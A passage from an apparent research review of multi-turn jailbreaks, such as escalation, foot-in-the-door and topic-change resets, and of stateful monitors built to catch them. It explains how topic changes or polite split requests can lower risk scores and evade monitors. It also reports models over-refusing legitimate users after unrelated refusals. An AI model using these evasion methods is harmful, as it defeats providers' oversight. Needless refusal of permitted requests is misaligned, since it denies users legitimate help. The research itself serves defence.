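| Foot-in-the-door (small agreements first) | 71.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% |
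| Several strategies, with restarts | 56.6% | 31.8% | 25.2% |

The three methods that backtrack, switch or restart lost 20 to 35 points when the budget shrank, and 12 to 36 points on the other models. Gradual steering and foot-in-the-door lost at most 8 points on any model. Much of the first group's success therefore comes from making many attempts. A limit on attempts would hamper these methods if the moderator could recognise that the attempts belong together, but it would barely affect the other two.

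This doesn't conflict with the order experiments. An adversary can change the content and order of the messages to make each run more likely to succeed, or increase the budget to get more runs.

Zhang and colleagues also repeated whole conversations. They gave the message writer from the gradual-steering method a single strategy and let chance vary its wording from run to run. Its success rate rose steeply over the first few runs and then levelled off. A writer with a prepared list of distinct strategies improved more slowly and ended at a similar level, so random variation was about as useful as a planned set of approaches. Because the experiment resampled full conversations, it doesn't settle whether many single requests would work as well. For providers, this means repeated probing can consist of several conversations that each look complete.

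When Zhang and colleagues swapped one component at a time, the message writer made the largest difference, while the repair component and the control policy brought moderate gains. The two strongest methods under the stricter conditions write each message after reading the latest reply, while the other three plan their messages in advance. Li and colleagues likewise found that, on four models, an adversary that reasoned over the whole exchange, including earlier refusals, scored 20 to 28 points higher than one with a fixed plan. The first adversary also had more plans to choose from, so its use of the history may explain only part of the gain.

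### What counts as a success

The ranking changes again in the last column of the table, where a success requires three automated judges to agree. Under this rule, Foot-in-the-door falls from 65.4% to 7.6%. The effect is just as large on other models. With the generous budget, Foot-in-the-door's success rate against GPT-4o was 86.8% by its own judge and 17.6% when all three judges had to agree. Many multi-turn replies are hard to classify. A model may decline the final request after supplying related material, and judges disagree on whether that is a failure, partial progress or a success.

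This affects the 71% that Li and colleagues report for escalation against GPT-4o, since they used the foot-in-the-door method and a single judge. Their grading instructions were different, so the same reduction doesn't necessarily apply. Comparisons between conditions are usually safer than absolute rates, because the same judge grades them all. But if escalation produces more borderline replies than persistence does, a lenient judge will exaggerate the difference between them. Requiring three judges to agree has the opposite weakness, because one overly strict judge can reject a real success. The true rate probably lies between the two figures.

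Judges can also make mistakes because they see too little of the conversation. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) measures the reliability of its judges as well as the attacks. Three models independently score each reply on a five-point scale, and an attack counts as a success only if at least two scores are 4 or higher. Each judge reads the goal and the latest reply but no earlier replies. If a model reveals disallowed content in pieces, each piece may score low, and a stateless moderator has the same problem. Owiredu-Ashley also warns that a judge with safety training may score harmful replies too cautiously, and flags the rounds in which a model grades itself.

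Checks of automated judges against human readers are rarer. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) reports one in which a person labelled 100 replies, chosen mainly from difficult cases, without seeing the verdicts of the two automated judges. The judges agreed with each other on 89 replies, and the human reader agreed with them on 81 of those. In seven of the eight disagreements, the judges labelled the reply a refusal and the human labelled it an answer. Searching replies for typical refusal phrases works less well. It put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, compared with the judges' 20.9%, because the model often opens with a refusal and then answers. For Claude Opus 5, which refuses in a more conversational tone, the phrase search found 7.0% and the judges found 11.5%.

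### Ten rounds against newer models

Owiredu-Ashley used the three-judge panel to follow 15 conversations round by round. An attacker model, trained for the purpose, pursued five goals against each of three leading models of early 2026, in conversations of up to ten rounds: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. The attacker succeeded in four conversations, three in the first round and one in the second. In the one that took two rounds, the target model firmly refused the first request, and the attacker then changed the request's stated purpose.

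All four successes came in the first two rounds. In most of the other conversations, the scores varied at first and then settled near outright refusal between rounds six and ten. If success had been equally likely in every round, the probability of all four coming so early would be about 0.3%. The goals may differ in difficulty, so that the easy ones succeed early and the hard ones never do. Or refusals may make further refusals more likely as they accumulate in the conversation, as they seem to in the persistence condition of Li and colleagues. Fifteen conversations are too few to distinguish these explanations or to estimate the overall success rate precisely, which could plausibly be from about 11% to 52%.

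The attacker may also have become less effective over time. It had learned from single requests, and during development it tended to drift from its goal in long conversations. Owiredu-Ashley added an instruction to prevent this, but drift could still explain some of the calm in the later rounds. In three rounds, all against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the attacker refused to write a message, so Gemini faced fewer attacks than the other models.

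These results differ from those of experiments in which escalation succeeds late, such as Li and colleagues'. Their adversary began with mild questions by design, so it could hardly have succeeded early. On Llama-3, for example, their evenly spaced schedule had a success rate of 0% after the first step and 68% after the fourth. Owiredu-Ashley's attacker pursued its goal from the first message, so a tracker that needs several turns to gather evidence would have raised its alarm only after each of the four successful attacks had succeeded.

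### A change of subject after a refusal

Jordan provides the cleanest evidence on how a refusal affects the next request. The study is named after the door-in-the-face technique from social psychology, in which someone asks for too much, is refused and then asks for less. In the original 1975 experiment with people, the technique raised agreement to the smaller request from 16.7% to 50.0%.

The 60 test requests are benign. Each asks for an opinion that a model might hesitate to give, such as which advertising agency is the most complacent about problems it has long known of. The larger version asks the model to rank every agency, to declare the ranking objectively correct, and to insult anyone who disagrees. Jordan put the smaller request to nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026, ten times under each condition:

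- as the first message of a conversation
- after a harmless factual question on the same subject, which the model answered
- after an oversized request on a different subject, which the model was expected to refuse
- after the oversized version of the same request, which it was also expected to refuse

The table shows how often the model then answered the smaller request, counting only cases where both judges agreed that it had. The harmless-question column comes from a separate set of conversations, where first-message rates differed from those shown by at most about two points.

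| Model | First message | After a harmless question | After an unrelated refusal | After a related refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.2% | 10.8% | 44.0% | 65.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.3% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 18.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.7% | 0.3% | 16.3% | 32.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.0% | 4.7% | 13.5% | 36.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 12.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.2% | 41.0% | 35.3% | 41.2% |
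| GPT-5 mini | 45.8% | 11.5% | 33.0% | 49.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.2% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.8% | 3.7% | 2.0% | 10.2% |

The related refusal corresponds to turn 5 of the schematic conversation at the start of this report, where the user asks for something milder after a refusal. The unrelated refusal corresponds to turn 6, where the user changes the subject. The milder request fared better after a related refusal than after an unrelated one on all nine models, by 0.7 to 22.8 points, but the difference was too small to be statistically reliable on GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Compared with asking outright, a related refusal helped on four Claude models, hurt on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and made no clear difference on the other two.

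After an unrelated refusal, five models became clearly less willing to answer, by 12 to 31 points. Only Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.5 became more willing. Changing the subject therefore doesn't return most of these models to a neutral state. This hinders adversaries, but it equally hinders ordinary users who accept a refusal and move on to another question. A moderator that penalizes users for past refusals would add to the caution that many models already show.

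The refusal may not be the cause, however, because the harmless question also lowered the rate on every model, and on some by more than the refusal did. Perhaps a factual opening makes an unsupported opinion seem out of place. No condition began with a harmless question on an unrelated subject, so the main experiment can't separate the effect of changing the subject from the effect of having refused. A smaller run, in which Jordan used requests from public test sets that six of the models sometimes refused and sometimes answered, points towards the refusal. In that run, a harmless opening no longer reduced compliance, but an earlier refusal of another request from the same category reduced it on all five models with at least 30 test requests.

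In the conversations with related refusals, Claude Opus 5 fully refused the oversized request only 57.5% of the time and often supplied part of the ranking. It answered the smaller request in 42.3% of cases after a full refusal, and almost always when it had not fully refused. Some of its increase therefore comes from continuing an answer it had already begun. Jordan's corrected estimate is still a gain of 34 points when limited to conversations with a full refusal.

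The gain disappeared in the run with public test requests, where no model answered significantly more often after a related refusal. When the judges confirmed that the model had refused the larger request, compliance fell by 16 points on Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 28 on Gemini 3 Flash. Most of the refused requests in these test sets are for something usable, such as instructions, code or a text to send, while the 60 opinion questions call only for a judgement. An adversary usually wants something usable, so these results give no reason to think that retreating after a refusal is an effective attack. But neither run included openly harmful requests or tested a later return to the refused subject.

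### Asking again in a new conversation

Jordan also measured what happens when a user repeats a refused prompt. After sending 7,664 prompts to six models, Jordan took those that a model had refused, left out the openly harmful ones, and sent each of the rest four more times in new conversations. Depending on the model, between 1.9% and 15.0% of these prompts then got a mix of refusals and answers. Jordan concludes that a model that refuses a prompt once will usually refuse it again.

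The estimate is uncertain, because the mixed share rises to between 22% and 35% if replies on which the judges disagreed count as answers. The estimate also leaves out prompts that a model refused once and then answered four times in a row, so it understates how often asking again works. Even so, the pattern looks more like the uneven case in the formal models, where a few requests are easy and most are very hard, than like a constant chance on every attempt. If disallowed requests behave the same way, plain resampling would fall well short of the calculated values in the first table, and escalation would have a real advantage over it. However, the models that Li and colleagues tested are about two years older and may refuse less consistently.

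These rates also cover only the model's own refusals. Anthropic's input classifier stopped 794 of the 7,664 prompts before Claude Opus 5 could complete a reply, slightly more than the 790 that the model refused. Jordan excluded these blocks, reasoning that an earlier turn could not change them. A person who retries on a commercial service may therefore also face a filter that responds quite differently from the model.

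Changing what a request asked for had a far larger effect than repeating it. Jordan took 265 refused requests for usable content, all from the benign or controversial part of the collection, and had a model rewrite each one as a request for an explanation of the same topic. Jordan tried each rewritten request in four new conversations, and the model never refused 263 of the 265. If the rewriting had made no difference, the expected number would be about 29. Jordan did not test rewordings that still asked for the usable content, so some of the effect may come from the new wording alone. At turn 5, a message that closely resembles a refused request may ask for something the model would readily give to anyone else, so similarity of topic is a poor reason for a stateful moderator to refuse it.

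## Tests of trackers that add up risk turn by turn

In the formal models, the tracker is given a number for the evidence at each turn. A working tracker has to compute that number from the conversation, so its designer must decide what to measure as well as how to add it up. Three designs from 2026 do this differently. Conversational Risk Accumulation (CRA), by Mishra and colleagues, combines three measurements of the conversation. THRD rates each request and raises the rating if the history looks suspicious. SafeDream feeds a learned risk score into the cumulative-sum test, CUSUM. Their designers mostly tested steady attacks, so the effects of changing topic described below are inferred from the formulas unless a test is mentioned.

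### Drift, disclosures and refusals

CRA's first signal is the distance between the conversation and its opening purpose. A small language model turns the opening request and a summary of the current state of the conversation into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that point in similar directions when two texts have similar meanings. With e₀ for the opening and eₜ for turn *t*, the drift is

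S₁(t) = 1 − cos(e₀, eₜ).

It is 0 when both point the same way and can reach 2.

The second signal covers what the chatbot has disclosed about each person, organisation or place. Every detail adds a weight according to its sensitivity, from 0.05 for public information to 0.35 for restricted information. Let *w* be the weight accumulated for one of these entities, *W* the most it could accumulate, and *a* the share of its listed details that the chatbot has disclosed. Then

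S₂(t) = Σ w·a² / Σ W,

with both sums running over all entities. Because of the square, a nearly complete profile of one person counts for far more than the same number of facts spread over several people.

The third signal follows the chatbot's refusals. The tracker marks each recent reply as a refusal (1) or an answer (0), fits a straight line through the marks and reverses the sign of its slope:

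S₃(t) = −slope.

A positive value means that refusals are becoming rarer. After rescaling S₁ and S₃ to run from 0 to 1, simple fusion takes a weighted average, by default

CRA(t) = 0.35 S₁ + 0.45 S₂ + 0.20 S₃.

Mishra and colleagues recommend that when the risk score crosses a threshold, the system first warn the user and ask what they intend, then require confirmations or switch to a more cautious model, and end the conversation only if the risk persists.

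Drift is measured from the opening, so any change of topic raises it at once, even if the new topic is innocent. If the adversary opened on the disallowed subject, drift peaks during the harmless detour and falls when the escalation resumes, which is the opposite of what a moderator needs. The measure works as intended only against someone who opens with small talk.

A change of subject probably won't erase the record of disclosures, but it may lower the index. If the sums cover only the entities mentioned so far, a chat about a film star adds a new entry to the denominator and almost nothing to the numerator. An index of 0.5 for one person would drop to about 0.25 once a second person with the same maximum weight came up.

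The refusal signal behaves oddly after a reset. Suppose the chatbot refuses at turn 4 and answers harmless questions from then on, and the line covers a window of the current turn and the six before it. Through turn 6, the refusal tilts the line upwards and lowers the risk score. From turn 8 to turn 10, the refusal is in the older half of the window and raises the score, and at turn 11 it drops out. The signal can't distinguish a chatbot that has become more compliant from a user who has stopped asking, so a legitimate user who accepts the refusal and moves on produces the same numbers.

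### A rating of the present, adjusted for the past

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, use a language model as the judge and need no training. At each turn, one prompt has the model rate the current request from 1 for harmless to 5 for most risky. Another has it read the conversation and decide whether the whole is heading towards harm. In doubtful cases and late in a conversation, a further prompt checks whether the chatbot's reply could help someone do harm. The score at turn *t* is

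F(t) = R + (1 − (R − 1)/4) · H, where H = √(α·h² + β·r²).

*R* is the rating of the current request. The value *h* comes from the previous turn's judgement of the history, and *r* comes from that turn's judgement of the reply. Each is a fixed penalty if the judgement was unfavourable and 0 otherwise. The weights α and β set the relative importance of *h* and *r*.

The factor in front of *H* gives history less weight as the current request gets riskier. History counts fully at a rating of 1, by half at 3, and not at all at 5, where the request is already risky enough to refuse. If *H* is 2, for example, a request rated 3 scores 4 instead of 3, and one rated 1 scores 3 instead of 1. The chatbot answers normally up to a score of 2.0, answers under added safety instructions up to 3.5, and refuses above that. It therefore refuses the request rated 3, which it would have answered under added safety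 instructions without the suspicious history.

The tracker also adds a penalty δ for a rising trend, defined as F(t−2) ≤ F(t−1) ≤ F(t). After its first refusal, it refuses all later messages in the conversation without evaluating them.

Before any refusal, a change of topic lowers *R* but gives the history its full weight. With *H* = 2, small talk still scores 3 and gets a guarded answer. If the user then returns to the subject with a medium-risk request, it scores 4 and is refused. This protection lasts as long as the judge still rates the history as suspicious. The formula carries no total from turn to turn, so the tracker relies on rereading the conversation, and enough harmless turns might change the verdict.

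The detour also breaks the rising trend, but only for two turns. As written, the rule counts equal scores as a rising trend, so a third equally harmless message brings the penalty back. A legitimate user whose messages all score 1 would also receive the penalty, and whether that changes the replies depends on the size of δ. Once the lock-out has started, changing the topic has no effect, but starting a new conversation still clears it.

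### A learned score in a cumulative sum

SafeDream, the tracker that Yan and colleagues built around CUSUM, extracts the chat model's internal state after each user message, before the model replies, and reduces it to 69 numbers. Five measure the state along directions that earlier research linked to refusal, and the tracker learns from examples how to compute the other 64. A small network converts these numbers into a risk score *r* between 0 and 1. CUSUM uses the log-odds of this score, ln(*r* / (1 − *r*)), as its evidence and their average in harmless conversations as the baseline κ.

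If the running total *G* is high but still below the alarm threshold, SafeDream examines the case further. A second network, which has learned how the internal state changes with each user message, simulates how the conversation might continue over the next three turns. It runs eight simulations with messages taken from known attacks and eight with messages from harmless conversations. The tracker then compares the average totals at the end:

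V = average G after attack messages − average G after harmless messages.

When the gap is large, a few more attack messages would push the total up sharply. The tracker raises the alarm early if *V* exceeds its own threshold and waits for more evidence if the gap is small.

Changing the topic can lower this total, at a rate that depends on the baseline. Yan and colleagues calibrated and tested SafeDream with harmless conversations on the same subjects as the attacks. An average message from these conversations leaves the total roughly unchanged, while talk about holidays should score lower and reduce it. Suppose the baseline κ is −2, which corresponds to *r* = 0.12. An escalating message with *r* = 0.5 adds 2, and small talk with *r* = 0.01 subtracts 2.6, so one turn of small talk more than cancels one turn of escalation. If the total drops below the doubtful range, the simulations don't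 run either.

In practice, the accumulated risk score may fall more slowly, because the model's internal state reflects the whole conversation so far. A message about holidays may score higher after a suspicious exchange than at the start of the conversation.

### Harmful conversations and their harmless twins

To test CRA, Mishra and colleagues generated 1,200 conversations of eight turns each. In half of them, the user works toward something disallowed by splitting a task into pieces, wearing down the chatbot's refusals, or assembling a profile of a private person. Each of these is paired with a harmless conversation on a similar subject. The main measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the tracker scores a randomly chosen harmful conversation higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking,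 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value below 0.5 means the tracker tends to score the harmless conversation higher.

Simple fusion reached 0.598 on the 240 test conversations. With the threshold set to catch 90% of the harmful conversations, it also flagged 67% of the harmless ones.

Fusion's scores varied widely around the average. It ranked almost perfectly on split tasks (0.985) and worn-down refusals (1.000), but scored 0.159 on personal profiles. The harmless profiles were of public figures such as Marie Curie and Alan Turing, and the name detector recognised more of them than of the invented private people in the harmful versions. The choice of harmless twins therefore caused part of the failure, but a tracker that counts names will also process many harmless history questions in real use.

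Mishra and colleagues then trained a small neural network, CRA-Net, that combines the three signals at each turn with the length of the reply, the turn number, the number of newly mentioned entities, the probability that the reply is a refusal, and the score of an ordinary single-turn moderator. Its AUROC was 0.993. After a language model reworded the templates used to generate the conversations, a retrained CRA-Net scored 0.829. Much of the first result therefore came from the repetitive wording.

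A larger set of reworded conversations added two more kinds of attack. In one, the user talks the chatbot into playing an unrestricted character. In the other, called context stuffing, the user places a harmful request among long harmless digressions. The last column of the table gives the result when CRA-Net was trained on only the other four kinds.

| Kind of attack | Simple fusion | CRA-Net | CRA-Net, this kind left out of training |
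|---|---|---|---|
| Task split into pieces | 0.941 | 0.905 | 0.339 |
| Refusals worn down | 0.997 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Profile of a private person | 0.417 | 0.971 | 0.418 |
| Unrestricted character | 0.268 | 0.864 | 0.745 |
| Context stuffing | 0.255 | 0.974 | 0.636 |

Context stuffing is the closest of these tests to a change of topic. The harmless versions contain similar wandering conversation without the harmful request, and simple fusion rated the harmless version riskier in about three pairs out of four. CRA-Net handled the digressions well after training on similar ones, but did only modestly better than chance on unfamiliar ones. Even the good result is only weak evidence about resets, because the harmful request comes once, in the middle, and the user doesn't return to it after a refusal.

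The last column is also a reason to be cautious about the other high scores. Without training examples, CRA-Net could still easily detect worn-down refusals, because a falling refusal rate looks much the same whatever the subject. No other category remained easy to detect, and on split tasks it did worse than chance. Mishra and colleagues therefore recommend it only for the kinds of conversation it has trained on.

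### When length gives the answer away

A tracker can also score well for reasons unrelated to risk. CoSafe, a public dataset of attacks on chatbots, contains 750 gradual escalations and 1,050 conversations of another type. Mishra and colleagues found that the escalations all have three user messages and the other conversations all have one. Counting messages is therefore enough to get an AUROC of 1.0, so simple fusion's 0.9999 on this dataset is no evidence that it detects escalation. Drift, for example, needs at least two messages, so it can only appear in the escalations.

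The comparison group also does not represent ordinary users. Many of its conversations are direct attacks in a single message, so a moderator loses points for correctly flagging them as harmful. GPT-4o-mini, which read the full transcripts, scored only 0.659.

Mishra and colleagues removed the difference in length by comparing the 750 escalations with 132 ordinary chats that also had three user messages. These chats came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. The AUROC of simple fusion fell to 0.083, meaning it rated the ordinary chat as riskier in about 92% of pairs. Mishra and colleagues attribute this to drift, which responds to variety of topics, because ordinary people change the subject more than these attackers did. In another check, the threshold chosen on CoSafe flagged all 120 ordinary conversations. For CRA's drift signal, at least, the harm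 to legitimate users who change topics has therefore been measured.

A similar test tried the trained version, CRA-Net, on attacks from outside its own benchmark. It used 222 ordinary chats and the 750 CoSafe attacks, which Mishra and colleagues describe as human-written. CRA-Net reached an AUROC of 0.919, although it had trained only on generated conversations. Qwen3Guard, a ready-made safety classifier that reads the whole transcript, reached 0.997. Llama Guard 3, a similar classifier from Meta, reached 0.695, although it had been almost perfect on the generated conversations.

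The attacks and the ordinary chats are equal in length, but they come from different sources and cover different subjects. CRA-Net's inputs also include signs of refusal, which are probably rare in ordinary chats. Such differences may account for part of CRA-Net's score of 0.919 and part of Qwen3Guard's score.

A good ranking also doesn't guarantee a usable threshold. With the threshold carried over from the generated conversations, CRA-Net caught 20.7% of the attacks and flagged 1.8% of the ordinary chats. A threshold that caught 90% of the attacks would have flagged 16.2% of the ordinary chats. Mishra and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 100% for Qwen3Guard at the same detection level. That is incompatible with its AUROC of 0.997, so they probably set the threshold for that classifier incorrectly.

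Mishra and colleagues propose choosing the threshold on ordinary traffic instead. For a variant of CRA-Net trained to disregard the kind of attack, a threshold of 0.492 flagged none of 1,000 ShareGPT conversations and caught every harmful conversation in the generated test set. At 0.476, the same variant flagged all of the ordinary conversations. The ordinary conversations' scores must all lie within 0.016 of the chosen threshold, so a slight shift in how people write could cause the tracker to flag almost all of them. Mishra and colleagues chose the threshold and measured the false alarms on the same 1,000 conversations, which favours the tracker.

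### How much each rule contributes

THRD's tests measure how many attacks it prevents rather than ranking. Ma and colleagues ran two automated adversaries against two small open models from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, using two sets of disallowed goals. As judged by GPT-4o, attack success rates ranged from 73% to 100% without a defence and from 0.2% to 4.0% with THRD.

How much tracking history helped depended on the adversary. Two existing defences that check each turn separately held one adversary to success rates below 7%. The other adversary, which coordinates its messages more closely across turns, succeeded on 17% to 86% of goals against the same two defences.

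For that stronger adversary, Ma and colleagues removed parts of THRD one at a time, with Llama-3-8B as the target.

| Version | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No defence | 86.7% |
| Rating of the current request, without the other two judgements | 33.3% |
| Without the judgement of the history | 26.1% |
| Without the rating of the current request | 25.4% |
| Without the judgement of the reply | 17.1% |
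| Without the lock-out | 5.2% |
| Complete | 1.6% |

The lock-out accounts for 3.6 of the 85 points by which THRD reduces the success rate. A provider that removed it would allow about three times as many successful attacks in this test but would keep most of the protection. Ma and colleagues think the lock-out may be too conservative for general use, because one mistaken refusal ends a legitimate user's conversation.

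The penalty for a rising trend probably contributes little. It needs scores from three turns, but 74% of the first refusals on Qwen2.5-7B and 91% on Llama-3-8B came within the first two turns. These adversaries showed their aim early, and Ma and colleagues expect attacks that spread their aim over longer conversations to be harder to stop.

The false-alarm test of THRD doesn't show how its trend penalty and lock-out would affect legitimate users in long conversations. The test used XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. THRD raised the share of refused prompts from 9.6% to 12.4% on one model and from 16.0% to 18.8% on the other. These increases are small for deliberately misleading prompts, but each prompt stands alone, so neither rule takes effect.

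THRD is also slow. Its judgements took about 15 seconds per turn on one model and 22 on the other, and most of that time went to rereading the conversation. CRA's signals took 0.07 seconds per turn in an eight-turn conversation, and SafeDream takes about 0.1 seconds even when it runs its simulations.

### Warning before the chatbot complies

Yan and colleagues measured how many turns an alarm came before the first harmful reply, defined as the first reply that at least two of three safety classifiers labeled harmful. On three collections of multi-turn attacks against Qwen2.5-7B, SafeDream raised the alarm an average of 1.06 to 1.20 turns before that reply, while five moderators that examined each turn separately raised it after the reply on average. SafeDream's AUROC was between 0.908 and 0.915, and it flagged 6.6% to 8.0% of harmless conversations.

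How early SafeDream detects an attack depends on what counts as a harmful reply. If one classifier flagging a reply is enough, the average detection on the largest collection shifts from 1.11 turns before the harmful reply to 1.53 turns after it. SafeDream still did better than the alternatives by this stricter standard, but an adversary who assembles an answer from borderline replies might already have some of them by then.

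On the same collection, removing SafeDream's running total produced the trade-off that CUSUM theory predicts. Without it, SafeDream caught more attacks (93.8% against 88.7%) and warned earlier (a lead of 1.49 turns against 1.11), but it flagged 13.8% of harmless conversations instead of 7.9%. Removing the simulations instead cut the lead from 1.11 turns to 0.53 and increased false alarms. Removing one way of triggering the alarm can't add false alarms by itself, so the two versions must have differed in some other way, possibly because the simulations also help train the risk score.

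SafeDream's false-positive rate of 7.9% per conversation is too high to justify anything stronger than closer monitoring. If one conversation in 10,000 were an attack, SafeDream would flag about 890 legitimate conversations for each attack it caught. The rate could be even higher on real traffic. GPT-4o wrote the harmless test conversations, and Yan and colleagues replaced any in which one of the three classifiers flagged a turn, so the test contains no harmless exchanges that such classifiers would wrongly flag.

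SafeDream depends heavily on the order of the turns, and shuffling them reduced its AUROC from 0.908 to 0.633. Ma and colleagues also shuffled the history that THRD's judge reads, and the attack success rate rose only from 0.7% to 1.3% on one model and from 0.8% to 1.2% on the other. With 100 goals, these differences are too small to mean much. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the results suggest that SafeDream detects escalation from the order of the turns, whereas THRD relies mostly on their content. A reset, in which the user changes the subject and later comes back, interrupts the escalation but leaves its content in the record, so it should be a greater threat to SafeDream. Neither experiment shows how large that threat is, because a shuffled conversation is much less coherent than one with a reset.

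### A running total with little to add

CUSUM did far worse in *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, August 2026), an audit of six published defences that work on the user's input. The audit used open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. One defence was a framework for monitoring a conversation after every turn, but its designers had not specified how to add up the evidence. Pratap and colleagues used CUSUM for this and tuned its threshold to a fixed limit on false alarms. They ran 1,000 four-turn conversations on each of six models, using attacks that spread a disallowed goal over polite, harmless-looking messages.

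| | Attack succeeded | No successful attack | All conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 2,526 | 3,474 | 6,000 |
| Flagged by the monitor | 306 (12.1%) | 523 (15.1%) | 829 (13.8%) |

The monitor missed nearly nine out of ten successful attacks, and it flagged conversations without a successful attack at a higher rate than those with one. Of the flagged conversations, 36.9% contained a successful attack, compared with 42.1% of all conversations, so the monitor was slightly worse at finding successful attacks than picking the same number of conversations at random.

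Pratap and colleagues call the conversations in the middle column clean, meaning only that no attack succeeded. Some of the 523 flags may be justified warnings about attempts that the model refused, so the 15.1% isn't a false-positive rate for legitimate users. This could also explain why the monitor seems worse than chance, although the attacks it missed are still failures. The monitor is more likely to flag openly harmful attempts, and the model is more likely to refuse them, which moves flags into the middle column. Differences between models also affect the totals. The monitor flagged 26.8% of the conversations with Gemma 4, where 21.0% of attacks succeeded, but only 12.7% of those with DeepSeek-r1, where 75.7% did.

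Pratap and colleagues trace the failure to an assumption behind CUSUM's guarantee. The net evidence must be negative on average in ordinary conversation and positive once an attack has begun. When every message of an attack looks harmless on its own, the evidence stays near its ordinary level and the total hovers around zero, even though the rule for adding it up works as designed. The short conversations added to the problem, since weak evidence needs many turns to reach a threshold and these conversations had only four.

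A keyword search rated the messages in half of the conversations and a language model rated them in the other half, but Pratap and colleagues report only the combined detection rate of 12.1%. Both scorers may have performed poorly, or one may have caught about 24% of successful attacks and the other none. The original monitor achieved a 93% success rate on its own benchmark, and Pratap and colleagues attribute the difference to less conspicuous attacks. But they supplied both the scorers and the rule for adding up the scores, which may also have contributed to the difference.

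The audit did not test SafeDream, so its numbers apply only to its own scorers. SafeDream's risk score draws on the model's internal state after the whole conversation so far, and its training used multi-turn attacks, so the evidence can rise even when the latest message is polite. Yan and colleagues also found the same weakness in scores that ignore history. When they replaced SafeDream's sequence model with a network that processed each turn separately, the AUROC fell to 0.517, barely better than chance. It is harder to predict whether SafeDream's score would rise under the audit's attacks, because its training and test conversations came from the same collections, and Yan and colleagues expect that it may need retraining for unfamiliar kinds of attack.

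## Tests of classifiers that read the whole conversation

A tracker fails when no message in an attack adds enough to its total. A classifier that reads the whole conversation doesn't need a score for each message, because it can assess a request using everything that came before it. It may detect, for example, that the answers to four ordinary questions together amount to instructions for a crime. What it treats as harmful depends on its training examples or the rules its designers wrote, so its test results depend heavily on the conversations used.

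### Reading messages separately, then together

Language models use attention, which compares every token (a word or piece of a word) in a text with every other token, so doubling the length of a conversation quadruples the number of comparisons. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-level detector that avoids most of these comparisons. At the lower level, a small language model reads each message separately and produces one embedding for the whole message and one for each token. At the upper level, a second network compares the message embeddings with one another and can also use the token embeddings for detail. For 24 messages of 256 tokens each, reading everything at once takes 37.7 million comparisons per layer of the network, while reading the messages separately takes 1.6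 million.

The detector uses the latest 24 messages, or about twelve turns, since user messages and replies count separately. It cuts off long messages at roughly 200 words. After the last user message, it outputs the probability that the conversation contains a successful or attempted attack.

Hu and colleagues trained the classifier on 98,626 conversations, about half of them harmful. In 4,657 of the harmful conversations, the user probes repeatedly, rewording a refused request until the model complies. The harmless half combines real dialogues with artificial ones that resemble attacks, for example because the questions become steadily more complex. The table shows the results on 14,038 other conversations.

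| Classifier | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Two-level detector | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| Same lower level, message embeddings averaged | 75.6% | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, whole conversation, majority of three assessments | 37.0% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, last four messages | 36.2% | 3.4% |

Llama did barely better with the whole conversation than with the last four messages, so a classifier must also learn which parts of the history matter. Averaging the embeddings gives every message equal weight and misses a share of attacks 16.5 percentage points higher than the attention network misses.

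If one conversation in 10,000 were an attack, the detector would flag about 300 harmless conversations for each attack it caught. That is better than SafeDream's 890 but still too many to justify blocking users automatically. The test probably overstates the detector's accuracy. A language model generated 55% of the harmful test conversations, largely using the same kinds of attack as in the training set. Hu and colleagues removed test conversations that shared messages with the training set, but that wouldn't remove similarities in style. Length may also help the detector tell the two sets apart, since deliberately long conversations make up 19% of the harmful set and 3% of the harmless one.

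Hu and colleagues list 14 sources of harmful test conversations but don't describe any of them as containing users who reword a request after a refusal, so the 92.1% is weak evidence of how well the detector learned to recognise repeated probing. They also define an early-warning time but report no measurements of it. If a provider ran the detector after every message, it would have many chances to raise a false alarm in each conversation, and the false-positive rate per conversation would rise above 2.8%.

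### Forecasting the violation

Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions*, built early warning into the output. After each turn, their forecaster, RECAST, reads the text of the conversation and estimates how many turns remain before the first violation. It gives the probabilities π(1), π(2) and π(3) that the violation will come in exactly one, two or three turns, and the probability that none will come within three. The risk score is

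R = π(1) + π(2) + π(3),

and the forecaster warns when R exceeds a threshold. To make the estimate, it searches both the recent turns and the older history for material related to the latest turn, and follows how this combination changes from one turn to the next.

The dataset contains 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless conversations. Lin and colleagues took the harmful ones from public collections of attacks and had a language model lengthen them. They made the harmless ones by having language models find and rewrite the turns that had contributed to the violation, so that the conversation ended safely.

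The forecaster flagged 88.3% of violations an average of 2.41 turns before they occurred, and it also flagged 12.3% of harmless conversations. The false-positive rate rose with conversation length, from 5.3% for conversations of at most three turns to 19.3% for those of eight or more. It also varied by subject, from 2.4% for misinformation and hate to 24.6% for privacy. Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.3 increased the average lead from 2.07 to 3.32 turns and the false-positive rate from 9.8% to 18.6%. An average lead of more than three turns means that some of these warnings came too early.

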